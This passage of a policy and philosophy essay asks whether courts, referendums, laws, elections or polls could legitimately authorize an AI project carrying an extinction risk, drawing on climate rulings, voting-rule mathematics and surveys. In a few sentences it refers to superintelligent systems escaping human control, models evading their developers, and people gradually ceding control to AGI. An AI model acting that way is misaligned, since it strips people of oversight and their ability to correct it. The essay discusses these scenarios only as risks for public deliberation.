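A majority can also endanger people by doing too little. In 2019 the German parliament passed a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030. Several groups, including children in Germany and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, complained that the law would not protect them.

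In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found no breach of the duty to protect life. The judges gave parliament considerable leeway because the science was uncertain and lawmakers had to balance conflicting interests. They also thought the country could adapt to much of the remaining danger from climate change, for example by improving flood defences and designing cooler cities. That reason for leeway does not apply to extinction, because nobody can adapt to it. Even for climate change, the judges said adaptation would scarcely be enough if parliament did nothing to limit warming.

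The judges did not decide whether Germany also had a duty to the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal. They said such a duty was conceivable but would differ in content from the duty to people in Germany, since Germany cannot build dykes in other countries. This difference largely disappears with a risk of extinction, because Germany could protect people at home or abroad only by helping to prevent extinction. Someone in another country who refuses the risk could therefore ask for the same protection as a German, although the judges' reasoning does not guarantee that she would get it.

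The complainants in Germany won on a different point, that the law said too little about emission cuts after 2030. By leaving so much until later, parliament might have forced drastic restrictions on people in the following decades. In its summary, translated as *Guiding principles on the decision of the First Senate* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court explained that fundamental rights protect freedom over time. It added that parliament must take account of reliable signs that serious or irreversible environmental harm is possible, even if the science is unsettled. The judges were concerned with future limits on freedom, but extinction would end freedom altogether, so their argument seems to apply at least as strongly to a project that risks it.

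The judges gave parliament until the end of 2022 to write the missing rules and required it to set the permitted emissions through ordinary legislation. A vote to approve figures drawn up by the government would not be enough, because it would lack the public debate that legislation involves.

A similar dispute in Switzerland brought judges closer to a conflict with voters, who narrowly rejected a law to reduce emissions in a June 2021 referendum. By then, an association of more than 2,000 older women, who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves, had taken the government to court for doing too little about climate change. JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024) reports that the European Court of Human Rights decided by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, and unanimously that it had violated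 the right of access to a court.

In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that action on climate change depends on democratic decisions and that courts cannot do the work of parliaments and governments. But it said that democracy "cannot be reduced to the will of the majority" in disregard of the rule of law. Courts therefore complement democratic politics by checking that it stays within the law. Two law professors from Lausanne had told the court that Switzerland could not use its domestic law to excuse a breach of its international obligations, and that a popular vote was not a suitable way to secure fundamental rights.

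A refuser might find it easier to trace the danger to its source than the Swiss women did. The judges explained that their earlier environmental cases had concerned specific sources of harm, while greenhouse gases come from countless ordinary activities worldwide. The referendum project would be a single, identifiable source. She might have more trouble showing that she was a victim in her own right, since everyone would face the same danger. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, four women who complained as individuals did not meet the criteria for victim status, and only the association succeeded. But a 10% chance of death is a far more direct threat to one person than most effects of climate change.

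Some Swiss newspapers thought the judges had gone too far. Swissinfo's *‘Absurd’ European climate ruling could harm democracy, say Swiss press* quotes a Tages-Anzeiger editorial, which warned that democracy would come under pressure if courts began to shape policy. The editorial expected frustrated voters to punish the Green parties.

### Whether judges may overrule voters

Waldron objects that when judges overrule a legislature about rights, a few unelected people get more power than the many citizens who disagree with them in good faith. In most of these cases, though, the judges left voters and their representatives much to decide. The Kalkar judges upheld parliament's choice, and the German climate judges made parliament take more of the decision itself, in public. Eckes argues in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism* that the Swiss ruling also strengthened democratic participation.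 The ruling made it easier for associations to bring cases, and it requires governments to calculate their country's fair share of emission cuts, which gives citizens a figure to hold them to.

The aircraft judgment is harder to defend on these grounds. The judges took away an option that parliament had chosen on a question that divides thoughtful people. The Basic Law's protection of human dignity cannot be amended away, so even a two-thirds majority could not simply restore the power to shoot down innocent passengers. Anyone who believes that elected representatives should settle such disagreements has good reason to object to this ruling.

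The collider test is easier to reconcile with respect for voters, because a project that judges wrongly stop can usually go ahead later, while extinction is permanent. Delay could still lead to deaths, so courts have good reason to require a coherent account of the danger before stopping a project.

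## What a vote on an irreversible risk would have to satisfy

Even if a vote can sometimes bind people who refuse a risk, perhaps because the risk is far below 10% or because doing nothing is also dangerous, a 60% majority might be too small. Germany requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament to amend its constitution, even though an amendment, unlike extinction, can be reversed.

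### How large a majority

The best-known mathematical argument for a bare majority comes from the political scientist Douglas Rae, whose result Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. In Rae's argument, a voter chooses a voting rule before she knows what the votes will be about, and she wants to be overruled as seldom as possible, whether the group approves something she opposes or refuses something she supports. If no voter expects to lose more often than any other, majority rule minimizes her chance of being overruled. Straffin (1977), in *Majority rule and general decision rules*, adds that no other rule does as well when the number of voters is odd.

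In the simplest case, three people each vote yes independently with probability 1/2. Under majority rule, one of them, Mia, loses only if both of the others vote against her, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Under unanimity, where a single no blocks a proposal, she can lose only when she votes yes, which happens half the time. She then loses unless both of the others also vote yes, so her chance of losing is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

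This treats the two kinds of defeat as equally bad, which seems reasonable for street lighting but not for a risk of death. Suppose an unwanted approval is *k* times as bad for Mia as an unwanted refusal. Under majority rule, each kind of defeat has a probability of 1/8, so her expected loss is (*k* + 1)/8. Under unanimity, she suffers only unwanted refusals, and her expected loss is 3/8 whatever *k* is. Unanimity is therefore better for her when *k* is greater than 2.

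A larger electorate can choose among many rules between a bare majority and unanimity. If approving a proposal harms each no voter *k* times as much as refusing it harms each yes voter, approval does less total harm only when yes voters outnumber no voters by more than *k* to 1, which means a yes share above *k*/(*k* + 1).

| Cost of an unwanted approval, relative to an unwanted refusal (*k*) | Yes share needed | Refusers whom 8 billion voters could overrule |
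|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Over 50% | Just under 4 billion |
| 2 | Over 66.7% | Just under 2.7 billion |
| 9 | Over 90% | Just under 800 million |
| 99 | Over 99% | Just under 80 million |

The 60% in the referendum case would be enough only if *k* were below 1.5. Even if nothing is worse than extinction, *k* need not be enormous, because an unwanted approval exposes a refuser to a 10% chance of extinction, not certain death, while an unwanted refusal takes away a supporter's 90% chance of a great benefit. If only expected years of life mattered, *k* could even be less than 1. In the earlier example, the young woman lost 1.5 expected years from approval and the old man lost 4.2 from refusal, which makes *k* about 0.36. A yes vote of just over 26% would then be enough. Anyone who finds that absurd probably thinks, as rights theorists do, that endangering people is worse than denying them a benefit.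 The formula turns that moral judgement into a threshold without justifying the judgement.

A high threshold can also leave most people disappointed. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017) look for rules under which at least one person can expect to get her way more than half the time, whatever pattern people's opinions follow. Supermajority rules don't meet this condition. If each member of a huge electorate independently has a 60% chance of supporting a proposal, a two-thirds rule will almost always block it, and everyone will get her way only about 40% of the time. In the referendum case, such a rule would disappoint 4.8 billion people instead of 3.2 billion. But Nakada and colleagues assume that having a proposal you support blocked is as bad as having one you oppose passed, so their result is no objection to a supermajority when *k* is well above 1.

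This reasoning is also hard to apply to a single vote on extinction. Mia chose her rule without knowing which side she would be on. But a cautious person already knows she will vote no, so she has little reason to accept a rule just because it would serve her well on average over many votes.

### The cost of reaching agreement

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, explains why a person might accept less than unanimity. The two economists ask which rule a self-interested person would choose in advance for each kind of decision. The more people who have to agree, the less she has to fear from other people's decisions. The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, explains that only requiring everyone's consent removes that fear completely.

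But agreement takes time and effort, and the cost rises steeply as the rule approaches unanimity, because each voter then controls something all the others need and can demand most of the gains in return for her vote. Buchanan and Tullock observe in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that if this were the only cost, the most efficient rule would be dictatorship. A sensible person picks the rule that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

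Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a bare majority, and think 51% is hardly better than 49%. A fairly low threshold may be best for schools or mosquito control, but they expect a person to insist on near-unanimity when a decision could do her severe damage. Their example is a zoning rule in some towns that requires nearly all the neighbours to agree before an owner can use a plot of land in a new way. It would be odd to require less agreement before accepting a serious risk of extinction.

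Requiring less than unanimity reduces the problem of holdouts. Under a 99% rule, no single voter could demand a large payment for her consent, because the developers could proceed without it. But about 80 million no votes would still block the project, so a government that controlled its citizens' votes could demand payment if its country were roughly the size of Germany. Under a 90% rule, only India and China would be large enough to do this. Under either rule, nobody could tell from the ballots which no votes were sincere and which were cast to extract payment.

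For a supermajority rule to protect people who refuse the risk, the law must also forbid the project until a supermajority approves it. Buchanan and Tullock mostly discuss rules for collective action, and without collective action people carry on privately as before, so a private developer may keep building. Suppose 60% of voters support the project and 40% want to ban it. The project stops if permission requires two-thirds of the vote, but goes ahead if a ban does.

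Buchanan and Tullock admit that their reasoning has little relevance where lasting divisions let people predict who will win. They also assume that everyone agrees on the voting rules. No such agreement exists worldwide, and some people who refuse the risk would reject any rule under which they could lose.

### Losing with no next time

People who lose a vote often accept the result because they may win the next one. In *The Limits of Legitimation*, Vobruba (2006) argues that outvoted minorities in the European Union accept a majority decision more readily if a later vote could reverse it. He borrows the sociologist Georg Simmel's distinction between a minority that gives in because resistance is useless and one that recognizes the decision as made by a community to which it belongs. Vobruba thinks acceptance is in real doubt only when the minority could leave. People who refuse an existential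 risk have nowhere to go, so their silence after a vote would not show that they recognized the result.

Vobruba also expects a minority to be less likely to accept the result when it has much more at stake than the majority, or when its members are concentrated in particular regions. Both could happen in a vote on AI. Some people might believe they were voting on their survival while others were thinking about their jobs, and most of the no votes might come from a few countries. But Vobruba is predicting what minorities will do, and a proceduralist could answer that they ought to accept the result anyway.

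In *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, a German study of reversible decisions, Andrae (2017) holds that majority rule is legitimate only if a minority that later becomes the majority can change the law. But changing a law may not undo its effects. A country can abandon nuclear power and still have to store the waste for ten thousand years. Andrae quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's remark that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively", and points out that this means little unless people can also reverse a decision's consequences.

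This objection to majority rule may seem to prove too much. Democracies have voted for wars, whose deaths are irreversible, and most democrats think such votes can be binding. The best reply is that irreversibility comes in degrees. Extinction would leave no later majorities, while nuclear waste narrows their choices but leaves them free to decide nearly everything else, including who should pay for storing it.

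Refusing a technology can have lasting effects too. Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, says that opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world, but forced it to burn more fossil fuels. If he is right, they did serious harm by stopping a technology, but later governments could still build the reactors, and some did.

A refusal leaves everyone alive to vote again, so developers can keep asking until they win once, and opponents have to win every vote. If each of five votes had an independent 20% chance of approving the project, the chance of at least one approval would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real votes would not be independent, because the same people would be voting each time, but developers would still have an advantage. Requiring two approvals several years apart would reduce it. Sweden's parliament has to pass constitutional amendments twice,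 with a general election in between. A similar rule would at least give people who lost the first vote a chance to win the second before the project began.

### What voters would have to understand

In the referendum case, everyone knows that the risk is 10%. For advanced AI, nobody has a reliable figure, and well-informed people disagree widely. In 2025, Häggström put the risk in double-digit percentages. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

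Aaronson stressed that his answer depended on the wording of the question. He thought the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century was much higher than 2%, and he expected AI to be involved somehow if one happened. The phrase "the risk from AI" on a ballot could therefore mean different things even to one expert. Experts also change their minds. In a later post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had, and that the least he could do was update his views.

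Voters would need to know the reasons behind an estimate as well as the number. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne divide the argument for extinction into two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Suppose one expert gives the first premise a probability of 20% and the second 50%, while another is certain of the first and gives the second 10%. Both put the overall risk at 10%. But if the ballot is about a project that is sure to produce extremely powerful AI, the first expert would put the risk at 50% and the second would still put it at 10%.

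People may also reject the danger because they have only one version of it in mind. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find it implausible that a superintelligence would escape human control, and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He thinks the more basic danger is the power such a system would give people, which would make it easier to create other dangerous technologies. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence would escape control might still take that danger seriously.

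Even voters who understood all this would have to decide which experts to believe. Suppose half the experts put the risk at 1% and half at 20%. A voter who would accept at most 5% will vote yes if she trusts the optimists, and no if she averages the two figures and gets 10.5%. A 60% yes vote might then come mainly from people who believed the risk was 1%. If it was actually 20%, those voters would have exposed the people who voted no to a risk that they would not have accepted themselves.

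One remedy is to ask voters for the highest risk they would accept and keep the project on hold until independent assessors find that the risk is lower. People would then argue about who the assessors should be, and the vote would mean little if the developers chose them. But voters could express a moral judgement without having to settle a technical dispute.

Nobody can expect 8 billion people to study the subject in depth. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe deliberative polls, which offer a partial solution. Organizers question a representative sample, let its members learn about the issue and debate it in small groups, and then question them again. The result estimates what the public would think if it had the same opportunity. Organizers could send that result to every household with the ballot, but it could not replace the ballot. Someone outside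 the sample has not agreed to anything, and if she refuses the risk, she may doubt that a week of reading would have changed her mind.

Revel and Pénigaud also discuss newer systems in which language models summarize people's opinions or predict how they would judge a statement. They think these systems can help a public understand itself, but warn against using them for binding decisions. That warning seems especially wise for a vote on AI, since the companies that want permission might also supply the models.

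### One approval or thirty-five

A voter who names the highest risk she would accept has to know what she would get in return. Aaronson originally put his "Faust parameter", the highest risk he would accept, at up to 2% in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. A 2% risk of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

Häggström describes the 2% as the risk Aaronson would accept rather than halt AI development, which is a somewhat different trade-off. Someone might accept a 2% risk to cure most diseases but no risk to learn what preceded the Big Bang.

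People can have different Faust parameters, but they must all face the same risk of extinction. A majority rule would permit any risk up to the voters' median parameter, while a 90% rule would permit only risks that at least nine in ten voters would accept. If more than a tenth of voters had a parameter of zero, a 90% rule would permit no risk.

A ballot must also state how many times developers may run the risk. Häggström warns about running a 2% risk with every new model. If the risks are independent, the cumulative risk over 35 releases is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. Voters could approve each release by a large majority without ever agreeing to a total risk that high.

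The 35 risks may not be independent. If the danger came mostly from one flaw that all the models shared, surviving the first few releases would be reassuring, and the total risk might stay close to 2%. But later models will also be more capable, so the risk from each might grow. Either way, voters should set a limit for the whole series of releases. To keep the total at 2% over 35 equally risky and independent releases, each could carry at most about a 0.06% risk, or one in 1,700. The companies would also have to share the limit. If five companies each treated 2% as their own allowance, the total would be nearly 10%.

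### The options left off the ballot

A yes-or-no vote can approve an option even when most voters prefer another that was not on the ballot. Suppose developers could go ahead now with a 10% risk, spend ten years reducing it to 1%, or stop for good. Going ahead now is the first choice of 35% of voters, waiting of 45%, and stopping of 20%. If the ballot offers only going ahead or stopping, and those who want to wait split 25 points to 20 in favor of going ahead, the project wins by 60% to 40%, as in the referendum case. Yet if those who want to stop would rather wait than go ahead now, 65% of voters prefer waiting to the winning option.

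In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) offer a model that can handle several options at once and is meant to derive a society's consent from that of its members. Each voter rates the options and says which ones she finds acceptable. A rule then selects the options society consents to, which may be all of them or none, and somebody later chooses among these.

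Dong and colleagues give three reasons for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better alternative exists. The second is the most relevant to refusers. Under a rule called the disapproval veto core, a group can block an option that none of its members accepts if the share of options they all prefer to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the electorate. In the referendum case, the refusers are 40% of the electorate and all prefer stopping, which is one of the two options. They cannot block the project because 1/2 is less than 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

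Dong and colleagues favour a variant, the approval-weighted veto core, which divides the size of the group by the number of people who accept the option. For the refusers, that is 3.2 billion divided by 4.8 billion, or about 0.67. They can block the project because 1/2 is greater than 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. With only two options, this variant amounts to requiring at least two-thirds of the vote, the same threshold as in the earlier calculation when *k* is 2.

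The refusers' power depends heavily on which options are on the ballot. The table shows a hypothetical case in which they prefer waiting or stopping to going ahead, but prefer going ahead to a reckless version with fewer safeguards. Everyone else in this case finds going ahead acceptable.

| Options on the ballot | Share needed to block going ahead: disapproval veto core | Share needed to block going ahead: approval-weighted veto core |
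|---|---:|---:|
| Go ahead, stop | Over 50% | Over 33.3% |
| Go ahead, wait, stop | Over 33.3% | Over 25% |
| Go ahead, go ahead recklessly, stop | Over 66.7% | Over 40% |

If the ballot includes waiting, 40% of voters can block the project under either rule. If it includes the reckless version instead, the same voters narrowly fail to block the project under the approval-weighted rule and fall well short under the other. Developers who wrote the ballot could therefore weaken the minority's protection by adding an option that nobody wanted.

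The principle about better alternatives might help the refusers more. If everyone finds some option acceptable, Dong and colleagues would exclude every option that anyone rejects. This would rule out the project if all 4.8 billion yes voters found stopping acceptable, even though they would rather go ahead. But the principle would no longer exclude the project if a single dying patient found stopping unacceptable, or if a single supporter falsely claimed to, since the model assumes that voters are truthful.

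Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including election surveys and people's judgements of AI-generated answers to ethical questions. In 50 of the 319 cases about AI answers, a simple majority threshold allowed an option that a minority should have been able to block. The disapproval veto core protected minorities, but in all nine election surveys it allowed candidates whom fewer than half the voters found acceptable. The approval-weighted version had neither problem.

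None of these tests involved a chance of killing the voters. The model doesn't represent probabilities or distinguish reversible choices from irreversible ones. Its blocking rules also ignore how strongly people object, so a person who fears for her life counts no more than one who is mildly annoyed, provided both reject the option and rank it equally low. A minority too small to block an option is still subject to it, so what the model calls consent is closer to authorization.

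### Input and control

Whoever writes the ballot has considerable power over the result. In *AGI and Democracy*, an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, Lazar and Pascal (2023) make a similar point about AI companies that invite public comment on their work. They accept that this input has improved some systems but deny that it amounts to democratic control, because the company still decides where to seek it. They also expect investors to set the agenda whatever the company's formal structure, because tens of billions of dollars are at stake.

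Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide first whether anyone should build AGI at all, and they call public approval a "democratic greenlight". They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can hold a technology back. If the public approved, Lazar and Pascal would want close oversight of the companies building AGI and a well-funded public alternative to them.

A referendum could give voters input without control, however many people took part. Voters would not control the project if a company could choose the date and wording of the referendum, and continue after new evidence raised the risk from 2% to 10%. To have control, they would need to be able to put their own options on the ballot, and the government would need to be able to stop the work later.

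That ability might not last even if nobody died. Lazar and Pascal expect that if AGI were better than people at governing, people would be tempted to let it carry out their decisions and then choose their priorities, and would gradually stop using whatever controls they had. Approving the project could then be irreversible even if it succeeded, because voters would no longer be in charge.

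## Whether existing laws, elections and polls amount to authorization

No country has held a vote on whether to accept an existential risk from AI. Companies keep releasing more capable models anyway, and their defenders can argue that the public has already agreed through its representatives, who know about the danger and have not forbidden the releases. This is true only if someone entitled to speak for the public has considered the risk of extinction and accepted it.

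### What a government permits by doing nothing

In most countries people may do whatever no law forbids, so a company needs nobody's permission to train a powerful model. The lack of a prohibition does not show that any legislature weighed the risk. In the 1950s no law forbade spray cans that released chlorofluorocarbons, because nobody knew these gases destroy ozone. It would be strange to say that parliaments had therefore authorized damage to the ozone layer. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, say that societies are making the choice about AGI "passively, by default". The judges in the Kalkar case could point to the Atomic Energy Act, by which the German parliament had chosen nuclear power. No legislature has passed a similar act in favour of superintelligence.

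In November 2023, however, 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". If governments know of this risk and still allow development, perhaps they have tacitly consented to it on their citizens' behalf.

Silence can express consent. If the chair of a committee proposes moving next week's meeting to Thursday, asks whether anyone objects, and waits, the members agree by saying nothing. As the philosopher A. John Simmons explained in 1979, their silence counts as consent because they know it will be taken as a yes, they have a definite time in which to object, and they can object easily and without suffering for it.

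Governments only partly meet the first condition. They know about the danger, but nobody has told them that failing to pass a ban would count as accepting a risk of extinction. The second condition is not met at all. Legislatures have no deadline for objecting, so a legislator who is waiting for better evidence has not missed one.

A country that objected by banning development alone would also give up economic and military advantages, and the risk would remain if other countries carried on. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Unlike silence, this is an explicit position, but it is a judgement about competition with China and doesn't imply that he thinks Americans should accept any particular chance of extinction.

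The argument is even weaker when applied to the silence of ordinary citizens. In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that a poor man consents to a government by staying in his country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Likewise, someone who stops using chatbots still faces the same risk of extinction.

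### Laws that make companies disclose their plans

California and New York have passed laws on AI risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

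The legislators who passed SB 53 considered catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also covers models that evade their developers' control. Extinction therefore falls within the definition, but so does an accident that kills 51 people. The law specifies what companies must tell the public, but it sets no level of risk above which a company must stop, so legislators left open how much danger the public should bear.

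A law can regulate an activity without authorizing the harm that activity might cause. A law that requires drivers to report collisions does not authorize collisions, and SB 53 treats a catastrophe as something to prevent. Regulation may still imply permission for the activity itself, since a law that requires factories to publish their emissions seems to assume that factories will operate.

The history of both laws also makes it hard to interpret them as authorization. In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of whether they were used in dangerous settings. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in its first version of the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul's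 amendments removed it. In both states, elected legislators voted for a limit on risk and an elected governor stopped it. The governors had a legal right to do so, but rejecting one method of control is different from accepting the danger. Even if they had accepted it, they would have done so on behalf of only about 59 million people, less than 1% of the world's population.

### Access for the government before release

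The US government has come closer to deciding on individual models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

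When officials have the power to stop a model and then allow it, their decision looks much more like permission than a legislature's silence does, and these officials answer to an elected president. But Congress did not create the framework, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The public cannot tell whether officials considered extinction, or what chance of it they would tolerate. If officials did accept such a risk, voters could not hold them responsible for a judgement the public had never seen. Officials also reviewed the physics of the Trinity test in secret, and few people would say that their review amounted to authorization by the American public.

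### Bills that would put the question to Congress

Some members of Congress want an explicit decision. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. As of early December 2026, neither bill is law.

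Under an approval requirement, a company could no longer treat the government's silence as permission. Regulators would make each decision, much as they do for new medicines, but Congress would have chosen that system openly. Congress could also tell regulators what chance of extinction was too high. The bill to ban superintelligence raises the question of extinction more directly than any other candidate here.

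Congress has not answered this question. Most bills never reach a floor vote, so a bill's failure may reflect the views of a few committee leaders. A recorded vote against the ban would be better evidence, but some members would vote no because they thought extinction impossible, and others because they feared that China would continue alone. The majority might include hardly anyone who accepted a serious risk of extinction. The Senate came closest to a verdict on AI regulation in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote left states free to regulate AI but did not set a limit on how dangerous AI may be.

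### Elections and votes on data centres

American voters chose a new Congress in November 2026, but the parties gave them no clear way to vote on AI risk. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. Labow wrote it for AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC. A voter who feared extinction might also have cared about prices or immigration, and her ballot would not show which issue decided her vote.

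Local votes on data centres, the buildings that house AI companies' computers, were at least about AI. By CNBC's count, voters in ten states decided 41 such measures that month, and the industry lost nearly all of them. Voters were deciding whether a building should stand in their area, and opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Rejecting a data centre also doesn't protect a town from extinction, because the company can build elsewhere and a model trained there is just as dangerous to the town. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters approved a local building but did not accept the risk of extinction on humanity's behalf.

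### What the polls asked

Pollsters have asked about the danger more directly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers human survival, and Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers a halt to development. In Australia, Roy Morgan asked a yes-or-no question about extinction.

| Poll | Question, in substance | Sample and date | Answers |
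|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
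| Verasight | Do you support a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place? | 1,509 US adults, 30 July–4 August 2025 | 67% in favour, 16% against |
| Roy Morgan | Does AI present a risk of human extinction in the next two decades? | 1,413 Australian adults, 2–4 October 2025 | 25% yes, 75% no |

The 73% of Americans who were concerned about survival and the 25% of Australians who saw a risk of extinction may disagree less than the figures suggest. A person can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it unlikely, and the Australians had to answer yes or no about the risk over the next twenty years.

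Poll results also depend on the options offered. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a pause, but didn't mention any drawbacks. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, likewise found that Americans want to slow development without stopping it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys to see how much such differences matter. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% took the middle answer. The size of the negative group varied with the wording, but it was larger than the positive group in all five surveys.

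However, people can view AI negatively without refusing to let it be built. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. Americans also do not represent everyone. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. Respondents were describing their feelings about AI in general, which for many probably means chatbots and translation, so their answers are little evidence of their views on extinction risk.

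Opinion can also change quickly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed. A company that had relied on the 2023 answers would have lost much of its support by 2026.

Even a stable majority in a poll would not be consent. A patient who tells a pollster that she approves of surgery has not agreed to an operation. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people, about one American adult in 125,000, and nobody had appointed them to decide for the rest. A poll is also not a vote, because its answers have no agreed effect. Respondents know this, so they have little reason to study the subject first. Organizers could give a sample the power to decide by announcing in advance that its answer would be binding, as Lawford-Smith proposes for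 geoengineering, but no pollster has done so.

Polls are more useful for testing claims about what people would accept. They can also show whom people would trust to decide. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that American adults preferred international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations to technology companies, which came fourth. Gallup found that 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed.

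### The risk that people say they would accept

Very few surveys have asked how large a risk people would take. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes one that did, a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. Half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

This is evidence against Decker's belief that everyone would take some risk of death for a much longer life. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, someone with 40 years left who accepted the offer could expect 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 years, a gain of more than 19. People who refuse are probably not trying to maximize their own expected years. They may care about future generations, as Häggström suspected, or doubt that anyone would deliver the benefits.

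If these Australians were the electorate, majority rule would permit a risk of at most about 1% for those benefits, half of Aaronson's 2%. A large majority would vote against a 10% risk. But the survey asked about catastrophe, which doesn't necessarily mean extinction, and people find small probabilities hard to judge. Nor can a sample of 933 Australians show what Indians or Nigerians would accept.

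The same survey found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe were extinction, the delay would avoid 0.045 × 8 billion = 360 million expected deaths. If AI would otherwise have prevented half of the world's 60 million deaths a year, the delay would also allow 300 million deaths, slightly fewer than it avoided. Most respondents also supported a 50-year delay. On the same assumptions, that would allow 1.5 billion deaths, far more than it would avoid among people alive today. Supporters of a delay that long must be considering something else, such as the loss of later generations, or expecting much less from AI.

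*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of extinction a benevolent social planner would tolerate for faster growth. The answer might help voters weigh that trade-off, but an imaginary planner cannot accept the risk for them. The paper also cites the prediction site Metaculus, where users in March 2026 put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The AI share is about three times the risk of catastrophe that half the Australians turned down.

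### "No one voted for this"

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban that would stay in place until the public agreed to lift it, so the lack of a decision would be a reason to stop. None of the laws described above amounts to the "strong public buy-in" that the statement requires, and polls suggest that the American public is far from giving it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also appeals to democracy, but he does not make development wait for a public decision. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that people inside Anthropic commonly thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied believing that humans should surrender any free will, and said he constantly stresses in his essays that AI must be "governed by legitimate democratic processes".

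In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) wrote, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Lovely thinks a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all. In September, Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use it, which, Lovely points out, assumes that somebody will build it. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide its model Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers.

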